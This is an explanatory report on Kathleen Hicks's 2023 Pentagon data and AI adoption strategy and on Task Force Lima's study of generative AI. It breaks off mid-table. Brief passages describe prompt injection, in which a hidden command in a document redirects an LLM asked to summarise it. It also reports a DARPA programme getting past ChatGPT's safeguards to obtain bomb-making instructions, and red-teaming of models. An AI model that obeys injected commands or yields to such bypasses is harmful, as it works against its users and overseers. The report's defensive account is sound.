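# Kathleen Hicks's 2023 Pentagon AI Adoption Strategy and Task Force Lima

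## Hicks's office and Pentagon AI policy before 2023

Kathleen Hicks was the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-ranking civilian in the Department of Defense (DoD), throughout President Joe Biden's term. In August 2023 she set up Task Force Lima, a temporary group that examined how the military might use generative artificial intelligence (AI), the kind of software behind ChatGPT. In November she released the *Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy*, a plan for spreading AI across DoD, which has also used the name Department of War since 2025. Both decisions were based on the view that the armed forces should adopt AI quickly and widely, as long as they build it on good data, test it as they go and follow published ethical principles.

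Most parts of the 2023 strategy dated from before that year, and some from before Hicks took office. DoD already had an AI strategy from 2018, and a data strategy and ethical principles from 2020.

### What a Deputy Secretary can order

The law gives the Deputy Secretary of Defense little power. Under the U.S. Code's *Deputy Secretary of Defense* section, the President appoints the Deputy with the Senate's consent. The Deputy ranks immediately after the Secretary, takes over if the Secretary dies, resigns or cannot serve, and otherwise does whatever the Secretary prescribes. Most of the Deputy's power therefore comes from the Secretary, and Secretaries have delegated almost all of their own. A 2015 Department of Defense directive gave Robert Work, then the Deputy, "full power and authority to act for the Secretary of Defense". The department's *Deputy Secretary of Defense* (2025) directive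 grants Stephen Feinberg the same power in the same words. The 2025 directive replaced one dated 11 February 2021, two days after Hicks took office, so Hicks very probably held the same delegation.

A memorandum from the Deputy Secretary carries the Secretary's authority and binds every DoD component, meaning each military service, combatant command (a joint headquarters that runs operations), agency or other major body. Hicks was also DoD's chief operating officer, as she noted in the Department of Defense's *Disestablishment of the Chief Management Officer, Realignment of Functions and Responsibilities* (2021). In that memorandum, she divided the duties of the Chief Management Officer, a separate post that Congress had abolished, among other officials under the Deputy's "control and oversight".

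Hicks also worked through councils. A month into the job, in the Department of Defense's *Governance Structure for Deputy Secretary Managed Processes* (2021), she confirmed the Deputy's Management Action Group as the main body for decisions on budgets and resources. She chaired it with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, and it typically met weekly. The civilian and military heads of the services had standing invitations, so an AI proposal that needed money or people from several services could come before all of them at once. By November 2021, there was also a lower tier of bodies that vetted issues before they reached the top, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Senior Governance Framework* (2021) lists an Artificial Intelligence Executive Steering Group among them. The framework also made Advana, DoD's shared analytics platform,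 the standard source of data for these meetings.

None of this guaranteed that the Pentagon's components would comply. Congress controls the department's funding, and the components have their own software and records, which they have reasons not to share.

Hicks was a defence strategist rather than a technologist when she became Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Department of Defense's *Kathleen H. Hicks* biography lists a doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a career in the Office of the Secretary of Defense that began in 1993, senior policy posts under President Obama, and several years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She served as Deputy from 9 February 2021 to 20 January 2025 and was the first woman the Senate confirmed to the post. Breaking Defense's 2021 profile, *Deputy Secretary of Defense*,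 includes more data-centric warfighting systems and the military rise of China among her stated priorities.

### The 2018 AI Strategy

Patrick Shanahan, one of Hicks's predecessors, approved DoD's first AI strategy in June 2018. The strategy was classified, and the public saw only a summary in February 2019, as FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported. Also in June 2018, DoD's Chief Information Officer set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to lead the work, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

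The Department of Defense summary describes a plan to build a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services, with the JAIC in charge. The foundation was meant to let people far from headquarters experiment. DoD thought the most transformative uses would come from the "forward edge", meaning users in the field, who could not be expected to assemble their own data stores and computing power first. The JAIC would run a few large projects itself, called National Mission Initiatives, and help components with smaller ones of their own.

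The summary described mostly modest uses for AI. It would pick out useful information from imagery, warn the crews of aircraft and vehicles of hidden dangers, take over repetitive office work and predict when parts would fail on equipment such as the F-16 fighter and the Bradley armoured vehicle. Nearly all of these are narrow tasks with answers that people can check. The summary also shows much of the attitude now associated with Hicks. DoD wanted a culture of "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale", and it acknowledged that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into the work it improves. It also promised a set of ethical principles, which it did not yet have.

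### The 2020 Data Strategy and VAULTIS

A model that predicts failures in aircraft parts needs years of maintenance records, but DoD kept such records in systems that could not exchange them. The 2020 Data Strategy addressed this problem. In the foreword, David Norquist, then Deputy Secretary, told DoD's leaders to "treat data as a weapon system". The department admitted in the problem statement that it had lacked the management needed to get trusted data to commanders in usable form, and that staff too often bridged the gaps between systems by hand, which caused delay and error.

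The remedy was seven goals, known by their initials as VAULTIS. The Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* of the strategy defines each by what a user of data should be able to do, and the aircraft example shows why all seven are needed. The data must be:

- **Visible:** an analyst can find out that the maintenance records exist and where they are.
- **Accessible:** the analyst can retrieve them.
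- **Understandable:** the content and context are plain, for example whether "hours" means engine hours or flying hours.
- **Linked:** the records connect to related ones, such as the supply history of the same part.
- **Trustworthy:** the analyst can rely on them for a decision.
- **Interoperable:** two services' records represent the same thing in the same way.
- **Secure:** nobody can read or alter them without authority.

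Several of these conflict. Giving more people access to a dataset increases the risk of a leak, but the strategy largely favoured sharing. It called for a move from the "need to know" to a "responsibility to provide", with restrictions only where law, DoD-wide policy, security, privacy or ethics required them. To enforce data policy, it proposed making compliance a condition for an authority to operate (ATO), the formal security approval that software needs before it runs on a DoD network.

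Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020) found that the strategy gave few specifics about implementation, and the components had to write their own plans. Hicks strengthened the strategy somewhat in May 2021 with a memorandum, *Creating Data Advantage*, that declared all DoD data a resource for the whole enterprise and ordered components to list their data in a common catalogue. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced both the 2018 and the 2020 strategies but kept VAULTIS.

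### From ethical principles to assigned tasks

In February 2020, the Department of Defense (DoD) adopted the five promised AI ethics principles, which cover office software as well as weapons. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had worked on them for 15 months, consulting AI experts, current and former DoD leaders and the public, according to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020).

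The first principle, *responsible*, requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for what the AI does. *Equitable* commits DoD to taking deliberate steps against unintended bias. *Traceable* means that the relevant staff understand the technology and how it was developed, and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. *Reliable* means that each system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. *Governable* requires that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

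The five principles are loose as rules. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and none of the principles sets a threshold that a system could fail or bans any type of weapon. A separate, older rule, DoD Directive 3000.09 of 2012, governs autonomous weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

Hicks's contribution was to try to turn the principles into somebody's job. In a Department of Defense (2021) memorandum of 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, she reaffirmed all five and set out six areas of work, which she called tenets:

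- governance, with clear oversight at both component and department level;
- warfighter trust, through training, testing and real-time monitoring;
- the AI product and acquisition lifecycle, meaning tools and risk management from purchase to retirement;
- requirements validation, so that responsible AI enters a system's specification at the outset;
- cooperation with allies, universities and industry;
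- a workforce that knows the subject.

Hicks gave the coordinating role to the JAIC and created a working council of representatives at the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent. The offices concerned had 14 days to name their members. The council had 90 days to produce a first plan for carrying out the six tenets and 150 days to finish it.

The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) was due in late October 2021, 150 days after the memorandum, but is dated June 2022, about eight months later. The Pathway keeps the six tenets as its structure. Under each, the council set a goal, divided it into lines of effort, and named the offices responsible for each line. The work included better methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which check that a system works as intended and suits its use. It also included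 a toolkit to help project teams apply the principles, and ways for users to report problems. Many of the planned procedures did not exist yet, so in the summer of 2022 programme managers could often find out which office was supposed to write the guidance they needed, but not read the guidance itself.

### A single office for data and AI

In December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which began work in February 2022 and reached full operation that June. It absorbed the JAIC, the office of the Chief Data Officer, the Advana platform and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers. The merger made sense because separate organisations had owned the AI strategy and the data strategy, and the first could hardly succeed without the second. The new office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary.

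Its first permanent chief, Craig Martell, had been head of machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. He had earlier worked at LinkedIn and Dropbox and taught computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School. Hicks put him in charge of military AI some months before the release of ChatGPT, which nobody at DoD had planned for. She approved the office's formal charter much later, two months before she left. This directive, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), sets out the post's responsibilities and authorities.

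### Why ChatGPT forced the question

Generative AI produces new content, such as text, computer code or images, whereas older military AI mostly classified data or made predictions. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model that works with text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage and adjusting its internal numbers after each error. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Further training, often with human ratings of its answers, makes it respond helpfully to a request, or prompt. It writes its reply one fragment at a time. This basic procedure does not check the reply against the facts, and the models of 2022 often produced false statements and invented references in fluent, confident prose.

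OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website built on such a model, on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within five days. Until then, DoD had mostly received AI through programmes with a contract, a sponsor and a stated task, and officials could apply their principles at each of those points. With ChatGPT, an officer or analyst could open a browser and ask for a draft briefing without going through any of them. Anything typed into the site went to OpenAI's computers, outside DoD's networks and the ATO process.

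The model also fit the principles poorly. A system that will attempt any written task has no "explicit, well-defined uses" until somebody sets them, and without a defined use testers cannot say what counts as failure. Traceability was arguably a bigger problem, since commercial developers disclosed little about their training data. Yet the military relies on reports, orders and regulations, so a machine that reads and writes had clear uses there. A ban would have given up that benefit, and issuing no guidance would have left each command to improvise. Hicks responded in August 2023 by creating Task Force Lima, with the CDAO in charge.

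That same month, Hicks announced Replicator, a separate programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, such as drones, to counter China's larger forces.

### Timeline, 2021–2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February 2021 | Hicks takes office as Deputy Secretary |
| 11 March 2021 | Hicks sets out the councils that the Deputy will chair |
| 5 May 2021 | Hicks issues the *Creating Data Advantage* memorandum |
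| 26 May 2021 | Hicks reaffirms the five ethical principles and orders a plan to apply them |
| 8 December 2021 | Hicks orders the creation of the CDAO |
| June 2022 | The CDAO reaches full operation under Martell; DoD issues the Responsible AI Pathway |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 10 August 2023 | Hicks sets up Task Force Lima |
| 2 November 2023 | Hicks releases the *Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy* |
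| 18 November 2024 | Hicks approves the CDAO's charter |
| 20 January 2025 | Hicks leaves office at the end of Biden's term |

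## The 2023 strategy: good data first, then continuous adoption

Hicks released the strategy at a Pentagon briefing on 2 November 2023. She said its purpose was decision advantage, DoD's term for making better decisions faster than an opponent. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), she argued that AI could make commanders' decisions quicker and more accurate, and that this could be decisive in deterring or winning a war. The 26-page document lists no weapons to buy and mostly covers what an office needs before it can use AI well, such as accurate records, computing power and staff who understand both.

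### The AI hierarchy of needs

The Department of Defense arranged these needs in a three-layer pyramid called the AI hierarchy of needs, in which each layer depends on the one below.

Quality data forms the base. An appendix divides quality into seven dimensions: accuracy, completeness, conformity to standards, consistency between datasets, uniqueness (one record per event), integrity (a known origin and no tampering) and timeliness. The VAULTIS goals separately cover whether people can find, combine and safely use the data. Both matter because accurate records are of little use if nobody can find them. DoD set no universal threshold for quality, so the owner of a dataset has to decide how much error is acceptable for its purpose. For example, a yearly count of trucks can tolerate far more error than a map of friendly positions.

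Even when errors in each field are rare, many records can contain at least one. Suppose an air force forecasts demand for a spare fuel pump from three fields in each maintenance record: the part number, the flying hours at failure and the date. If each field is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three fields would be right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of records. About one record in seven would contain a mistake. With ten such fields, the share of records without mistakes would fall to about 60%.

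Real errors are rarely independent. If one careless clerk gets whole records wrong, the errors are concentrated in those records, and as many as 95% of the three-field records could be error-free. The kind of error often matters more than the number. Random errors mostly make a forecast less precise, but a base that always logs failed pumps under an old part number will make the pump look more reliable than it is. Collecting more records from that base will not fix this, nor will a more sophisticated model trained on them.

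The middle layer, "insightful analytics and metrics", consists of basic models and charts that show leaders what is happening in their area and which variables drive it. For the fuel pump, this could be a count of failures by base and aircraft age. A commander who does not know the current failure rate cannot tell whether an AI forecast is any good.

Responsible AI is at the top of the pyramid. DoD defined it as designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with the five ethical principles, while also delivering better and faster results. In this scheme, a system that works but ignores the principles is not fit to use, and checking for responsibility only at the end would be too late.

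Data governance, the rules on who owns a dataset and who may use it, supports the pyramid's lower two layers. Assurance, which is DoD's testing and evaluation (TEVV), supports the top one. Enablers such as digital talent surround the pyramid. DoD acknowledged that its outdated technology put off recruits from leading private companies. It planned to retrain existing staff, for instance as data architects and data stewards, and to look for reservists and others whose military jobs did not use their digital skills.

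### Fielding a simple version first

DoD expected data to improve through use. A strict reading of the pyramid would require every office to finish cleaning its data before using AI, and some offices would never finish. In the strategy's example, a user asks for an advanced decision-support model that can rerun a problem under changed assumptions. The developers could first field a simpler dashboard that shows the current state, which would help the user understand the present better and put more sophisticated questions to the later model. A dashboard of fuel-pump failures would probably also expose bad records quite soon, because a mechanic at a base wrongly listed as having no failures would notice the error.

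DoD called its general method agile adoption. Developers release a basic working version, and users try it in realistic conditions. Testers and subject experts examine the results, and the team corrects the faults in the next release. DoD wanted deployment to take "hours or days, not months or years". It proposed to manage the risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment", with each release reducing them a little further.

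Continuous adoption suits a dashboard, where errors do little harm and someone soon notices them. It is less clearly suited to a targeting aid, whose worst errors may be rare and may kill people before the second release. The strategy calls for "rigorous testing" before wide adoption and for "risk-adjusted" governance, but it does not say how much testing a dangerous system needs before its first users get it.

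### Why the strategy names no winning weapons

Craig Martell, whose office wrote the strategy, told reporters that "what wins today might not win tomorrow". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023) reports that the CDAO had therefore declined to pick a few AI capabilities to beat America's adversaries, and had tried instead to strengthen the organisation that would have to keep producing new ones. ChatGPT supports his argument, since a Pentagon list of winning technologies from the summer of 2022 would probably not have put chatbots near the top. Even the 2023 strategy was slow to catch up. Hicks said it took account of generative AI, but its main text, which security reviewers had cleared that June, never uses the term.

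Martell's choice has a cost, since an organisation told to get better at everything has no obvious first thing to fund. In place of chosen weapons, DoD listed five outcomes that together make up decision advantage:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace;
- adaptive planning and use of forces;
- fast, precise and resilient kill chains, a kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it;
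- resilient supply and maintenance;
- efficient business operations.

Office work is on the list because, in DoD's view, success in combat depends on hundreds or thousands of decisions that people make far from the front. Six goals support the outcomes:

- improve basic data management;
- deliver useful tools for both business and joint warfighting;
- strengthen governance and remove policy barriers;
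- invest in computing infrastructure that different components run but can connect;
- build partnerships with industry, universities, allies and other agencies;
- expand the digital workforce.

### Local ownership, with one exception

DoD kept the people who produce data in charge of it. Each team was to treat its dataset as a product, with users to satisfy, quality standards, access controls and a clearly accountable owner. A central team managing everyone's data would have been responsible for records about equipment its members had never seen. DoD admitted that local ownership would not make the organisation any less complex.

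The strategy applied a similar rule to computing. Offices with common needs that could migrate easily were to move quickly to shared services, while those with highly specialised needs would keep their own.

The strategy made an exception for AI development platforms. Because few people in DoD knew how to adapt AI systems safely, it called for components to centralise certain platforms for building and deploying AI and then share them. An earlier shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation, was a mixed precedent. It belonged to the JAIC, the CDAO's predecessor, and by January 2023 officials had merged key parts of it into Advana. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that DoD had stopped supporting the shared platform and that users had adopted alternatives. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, records this in its running updates to *Artificial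 Intelligence* (2022).

For software in general, the rule was "adopt-buy-create". A manager who needs a forecasting tool first looks for one that another part of DoD already sponsors. If there is none, the manager buys a commercial product, on terms that protect DoD's rights in its data and avoid dependence on one supplier. DoD writes its own software only for military tasks that no existing product can handle, which often means real-time software tied to custom hardware. This order saves scarce engineers for work that only the government can do. It also makes clean data more valuable, because an office with clean data can switch to a better commercial model when one appears.

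### One deadline and no targets

The strategy set one firm deadline. Each component had until 1 January 2024, 60 days after publication, to name the office responsible for carrying out the strategy. Components would then tailor the work to their missions and to their own assessments of how mature their data was. The CDAO would review the strategy every year and report through the CDAO Council, a committee of senior deputies from across DoD. The CDAO and the components would agree on performance measures later.

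It would be hard to show that the strategy had failed, because it has no budget, no numerical targets and no date by which any system must work. Martell in effect replied that a single plan could not fit services with "wildly different needs", different starting points and different infrastructure. He was surely right about a single target, since an accuracy rate that is easy for a payroll office may be impossible for a unit collecting data under fire. Hicks told DefenseScoop that unpredictable funding from Congress made it very hard to project when DoD would be ready for AI.

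This reply is only partly convincing, because components that differ can be given different targets. Each could have published its own starting point and a date for improving on it. A component that grades its own maturity and sets its own pace can also do very little and still break no rules. Whether anyone could hold the components to the strategy therefore depended on the guidance and measures the CDAO had promised to add.

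### The guidance appeared, but results did not

The CDAO circulated its implementation guidance in March 2024, about four months after the strategy. The DoD Inspector General still regarded the guidance as a draft that June. Its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024) warned that the CDAO might be unable to oversee the strategy without an approved plan. The CDAO answered that the signed strategy already gave it the authority, so the guidance didn't need a separate signature. (The CDAO's letter dates the guidance to March 2023, before the strategy came out, presumably by mistake.) The CDAO then supplied a final version, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation.

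Work on the metrics was slower. People from 44 DoD organisations attended working group meetings in March and May 2024, and the group issued a work plan for the metrics. It was due to report to the CDAO Council at the end of fiscal year 2024 and annually after that. Neither the Inspector General's report nor GAO's later updates include results from the metrics or describe a completed annual review.

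The Inspector General also found confusion over who was in charge. More than 60 policy documents still named one of the four organisations that the CDAO had absorbed in 2022, and the new policies being drafted addressed only six of those documents. The CDAO and DoD's Chief Information Officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for some of it. This was an early problem for the strategy, which relied on governance to support the lower layers of its pyramid.

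GAO judged the strategy more favourably. In March 2022 it had found that DoD's nine AI strategies and plans lacked full descriptions of resources and risks, and it made seven recommendations. It has since closed six, three of them because of the 2023 strategy or its guidance. It closed the central one, which called for a comprehensive strategy, because the new document covered data, governance, performance and monitoring, the four principles of GAO's own AI accountability framework, although the 2023 strategy has no budget either. GAO also accepted processes for yearly reviews and for developing indicators, without waiting for a review or an indicator. The seventh recommendation, for guidance on which organisation does what, was still open in August 2026, when officials expected to finish by April 2027.

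DoD lacked basic information it needed to meet the strategy's talent goal. Six weeks after Hicks's briefing, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that DoD could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. DoD therefore could not forecast how many more people it would need. As of August 2024, DoD planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 but said it needed more money to do so. As of September 2025, it had not given GAO a further update.

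### What GAO found on Responsible AI in 2026

GAO returned to the subject on 14 October 2026 with *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on Responsible AI. Its most quoted finding, reported in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, is that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The 64 efforts come from the 2022 Pathway and so predate Hicks's strategy, although the strategy reaffirmed the Pathway's objectives. Their completion measures progress only on the top layer of the pyramid, and only indirectly, because finishing one may mean that an office has appointed an official or written a guide. It does not show whether DoD's maintenance records became more accurate.

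DoD had set numerical targets for this layer, at least. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared GAO's count with DoD's goals of completing 56% of the efforts by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. The 35 finished efforts come to about 55%, so in April 2026 DoD was still one effort short of its target for fiscal year 2024, which had ended some 18 months earlier. GAO also found that the CDAO had counted completed tasks but had no metrics for Responsible AI itself.

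Understaffing probably explains some of the delay. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The CDAO used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

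The working council that Hicks set up in May 2021 did not meet from late 2024, near the end of her term, until August 2025, well into the next administration. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that four components told GAO they had run into problems in those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had difficulty getting other components' practices. A decentralised strategy needs somewhere for components to share practices, and for much of a year this one lacked its main forum on Responsible AI. The council has since met again, but it still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets.

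GAO also surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025, asking each about one AI use case. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the main results:

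| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 had taken one |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said the use case had none |

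Most components had committees, but checks on the particular system were less consistent. The four that had identified no operational risks are hard to interpret, because the system may be harmless or nobody may have looked. GAO warned that the results do not represent the whole department, and ten cases are few compared with the 378 that DoD had counted by February 2026, a total that officials thought was too low. Most of the survey period also fell within the council's long gap, so the answers may describe a low point.

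In its written answer, the Marine Corps noted that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force complained in its answer that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. This lack of disclosure is a predictable problem with the "adopt-buy-create" approach in Hicks's strategy. A component that buys a commercial model gets it sooner than it could build one, but may be unable to audit it as the traceability principle requires.

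GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the Responsible AI Division's staffing. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email, and GAO has given no date for either.

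## Task Force Lima: testing generative AI before wide use

When Hicks released the strategy in November 2023, Task Force Lima had been working on generative AI for almost three months. Its 18-month assignment was to find out where LLMs could help the military, what risks they posed and what DoD would have to change to use them.

### The memorandum of 10 August 2023

Hicks gave her reasons for creating the task force in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). LLMs could now write with a level of detail and "apparent coherence" that used to require a human author, and she expected both new opportunities and "significant new risks". In her view, DoD therefore faced "an imperative to explore" the technology while working out how to protect itself. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon establishes Task Force Lima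 to study generative AI issues* says a chatbot might find files or answer routine questions for staff, while an opponent might use the same technology for disinformation, impersonation and cyberattacks.

The CDAO led the task force through its Algorithmic Warfare Directorate, with Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo as mission commander. The CDAO said his team would include people from the Joint Staff, the services, other DoD agencies and the intelligence community, and that companies and universities would supply expert advice. Hicks also named five Pentagon offices that would work closely with the task force. Each kept its existing responsibilities, so the acquisition office was still in charge of buying and the Chief Information Officer was still in charge of networks and cybersecurity. If a rule stood in the way, the task force could only recommend that those responsible for it change it.

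Hicks gave the group five objectives:

- speed up promising projects, especially ones that several components could share;
- bring scattered research and development efforts into one community of practice;
- evaluate solutions in every respect that affects a military unit, from doctrine and training to equipment, staff and policy;
- educate people and build a culture of responsible use;
- coordinate DoD's dealings with other agencies, allies, universities, civil society and industry.

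The task force was to pass its lessons to the Responsible AI Working Council, a body of component representatives that Hicks had created in 2021. Components would then use the lessons in their own projects and policies. Matters that needed a decision from senior leaders would go through the CDAO Council to the Deputy's Management Action Group, which Hicks co-chaired. This arrangement broke down when the working council stopped meeting in late 2024, just as the task force was finishing.

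### Interim rules for public chatbots

Staff could already open ChatGPT in a browser, so the task force's first product was a set of interim rules, issued in late 2023 under Martell's direction. DoD kept the text internal, but a CDAO spokesperson described its main points to DefenseScoop, which reported them in *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*.

DoD did not ban the tools outright, but told components to document the risks of each use, decide which risks they could accept and justify the decision. Staff could enter material into a public chatbot only if DoD had already approved it for public release. This ruled out classified information and controlled unclassified information, a category that includes personal and health data. It also ruled out most of an office's ordinary drafts and emails, which are not secret but have not been approved for release. Staff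 remained accountable for any decision they made with a chatbot's help, and DoD advised them to check its answers. DoD encouraged but did not require them to label documents they had written with AI.

Lugo explained that caution about inputs was needed because researchers were still learning how much information a skilled user could extract from a model, including information that other people had typed into it. He still thought public chatbots were useful for tasks such as writing first drafts of documents unrelated to operations.

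The services could set stricter rules of their own. In December 2024, the Marine Corps issued guidance telling commands to form task forces to evaluate potentially useful tools, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’* (2025).

Even a user who followed the input rule could have caused a leak, because harmless facts can add up to a secret. In DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* (2024), Lugo gave the example of several small details about a unit's activities that together reveal where it will be and when. Maintenance manuals could have the same effect. Intelligence analysts have always been able to combine such details, but an LLM can do it much faster and from far more material. It may also produce a false result, so an official who sees an apparent secret in a chatbot's answer cannot be sure it is real.

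Lugo said he had to finish a classification guide on this problem before he could claim "mission complete". The task force's closing summary, ten months later, doesn't mention a finished guide and lists classification by aggregation as a subject that still needed research.

### More than 180 proposed uses

The task force invited people across DoD and the federal government to submit ideas through an online portal. On 2 November 2023, Hicks told reporters that DoD had found more than 180 cases where generative AI might add value. *AI Easier to Exploit Than Expected, Defense Officials Say; Kathleen Hicks Quoted* (Jones, 2024) gives three of her examples: writing and debugging software, speeding up battle damage analysis, and summarising open and classified texts in a way that readers could verify. Some units had built their own models and were testing them under human supervision.

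The number of proposals measures interest more than usefulness, since a proposal can turn out to be a bad idea. Two of the three examples suggest that a sensible way to choose among proposals is to favor those whose output people can check. A programmer can run the code, and an analyst can compare the summary with the original. Battle damage assessments are harder to check, because the people who could confirm what a strike destroyed are usually on the other side.

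DoD also needed companies to tell it what their models could do. At a symposium in Washington in February 2024, Martell admitted that DoD had been "too quiet" about its problems and told the technologists, "We really need your help." He promised them more access to government data and a chance to work with military users, according to The Washington Times (2024). The company Scale AI agreed to build benchmark tests for LLMs using DoD's own terminology and documents. These tests mattered because a model that does well on public tests may still misread a military abbreviation. Separate "red teams" attacked models to find their weaknesses.

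At the same event, Martell doubted that DoD should rely on models it had built itself. He thought companies would always be ahead and that paying them would be more efficient. The Air Force and the Army kept experimenting with their own systems, but his view eventually prevailed.

### Hicks's judgement of November 2023

At the briefing where she gave the figure of 180 uses, Hicks also said that most commercial systems based on LLMs "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", which she said was required for responsible operational use. She had a strong case at the time, because models often invented facts, which made them hard to call reliable, and were poorly protected against misuse. According to The Washington Times, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DoD's long-range research agency, had got past ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained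 instructions for making a bomb.

Her statement was about the products on sale in late 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. She left room for drafting and experiments, and the word "yet" implied that she expected the models to improve. They have improved greatly, so her judgement is poor evidence about the models of 2026. But part of her objection may still apply, because a more capable model is not necessarily more traceable. In 2025 the Air Force was still complaining to GAO about how little companies disclosed.

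### Four findings

The task force's conclusions became public on 11 December 2024 in the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, which is about three pages long and contains four main findings.

**Only experiments can show which of the many possible uses work.** The task force found "widespread opportunities" in both operations and administration. Whether an LLM will save a logistics officer time depends on the officer's documents, the wording of the request and how long it takes to check the answer, so it can't be determined from the model's specification. Units that tried the tools found new uses but also technical and policy problems, and they had particular trouble expanding successful trials. Many pilot projects relied on "visionary leaders with deep technical knowledge", whom other units may not have.

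The task force named technical limits that make some uses of generative AI dangerous: hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact), poor explainability, security flaws and weak test methods. Poor explainability means that nobody can reliably trace an answer back through the billions of numbers inside a model, so an analyst who finds one mistake cannot easily tell whether to expect similar ones. One well-known security flaw is that an LLM receives its instructions and its material as the same kind of text. An opponent can hide a command in a document, and the model may follow it when somebody asks for a summary.

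Testing a sample of a model's output cannot prove that the model makes no errors. If testers check 300 summaries and find none wrong, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But at a 1% error rate, half a million people who each asked for one summary a day would receive 5,000 faulty ones daily. The calculation also assumes that the test documents resemble the ones people will use, which is hard to ensure when users can type anything. The task force concluded that leaders should use generative AI only for tasks that suit it, and that users must understand its limits before they apply it where safety or security is at stake.

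DoD had too few skilled people and too little computing power. An LLM has to do a large calculation for every reply, usually on scarce specialised chips, so costs rise with each user and each question. A trial that works for 50 people may be unaffordable for 50,000. Even DoD's most advanced pilots were already short of computing power. Classified work made the shortage worse because it needs secure data centres, which suppliers will not build until they know how much capacity DoD wants. In July 2024, Radha Plumb, who had succeeded Martell as head of the CDAO, called the models "hugely infrastructure-dependent". Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force* (2024) reports that she was discussing with the Chief Information Officer how these needs would affect future budgets.

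DoD's buying and security rules were designed for hardware. When DoD buys a vehicle, it normally fixes the requirements, has a company build to them, tests the result and then maintains it for decades. The developer of an LLM may replace it within months, and each new version can behave differently on tasks the old one handled well. Testing therefore has to continue for as long as anyone uses the product, and a contract with one test near the end does not pay for continued testing.

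The authority to operate (ATO) raises a similar problem. An official reviews a particular system, including its software, connections and safeguards, then accepts the remaining risk and signs an approval that often lasts up to three years. If the supplier changes the model, the approval no longer matches the system. DoD can keep the old version and fall behind, or repeat the review with every update. Neither option fits the strategy's aim of deploying software in "hours or days". Even if the model stays the same, people keep discovering new ways to attack it, and the task force found that these threats changed faster than the approval rules.

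### What the task force recommended

The task force wanted DoD to keep running pilots, and to attach testers to them from the start. It favoured commercial models, with DoD's own research confined to military tasks that no product could handle. It also asked for simpler policies, better training and more computing power so that the best pilots could grow. Finally, it recommended that DoD close the task force and continue the work as eight separate efforts:

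| Continuing task | Offices to assist the CDAO |
|---|---|
| Set up places and exercises for testing pilots | Defense Innovation Unit; combatant commands |
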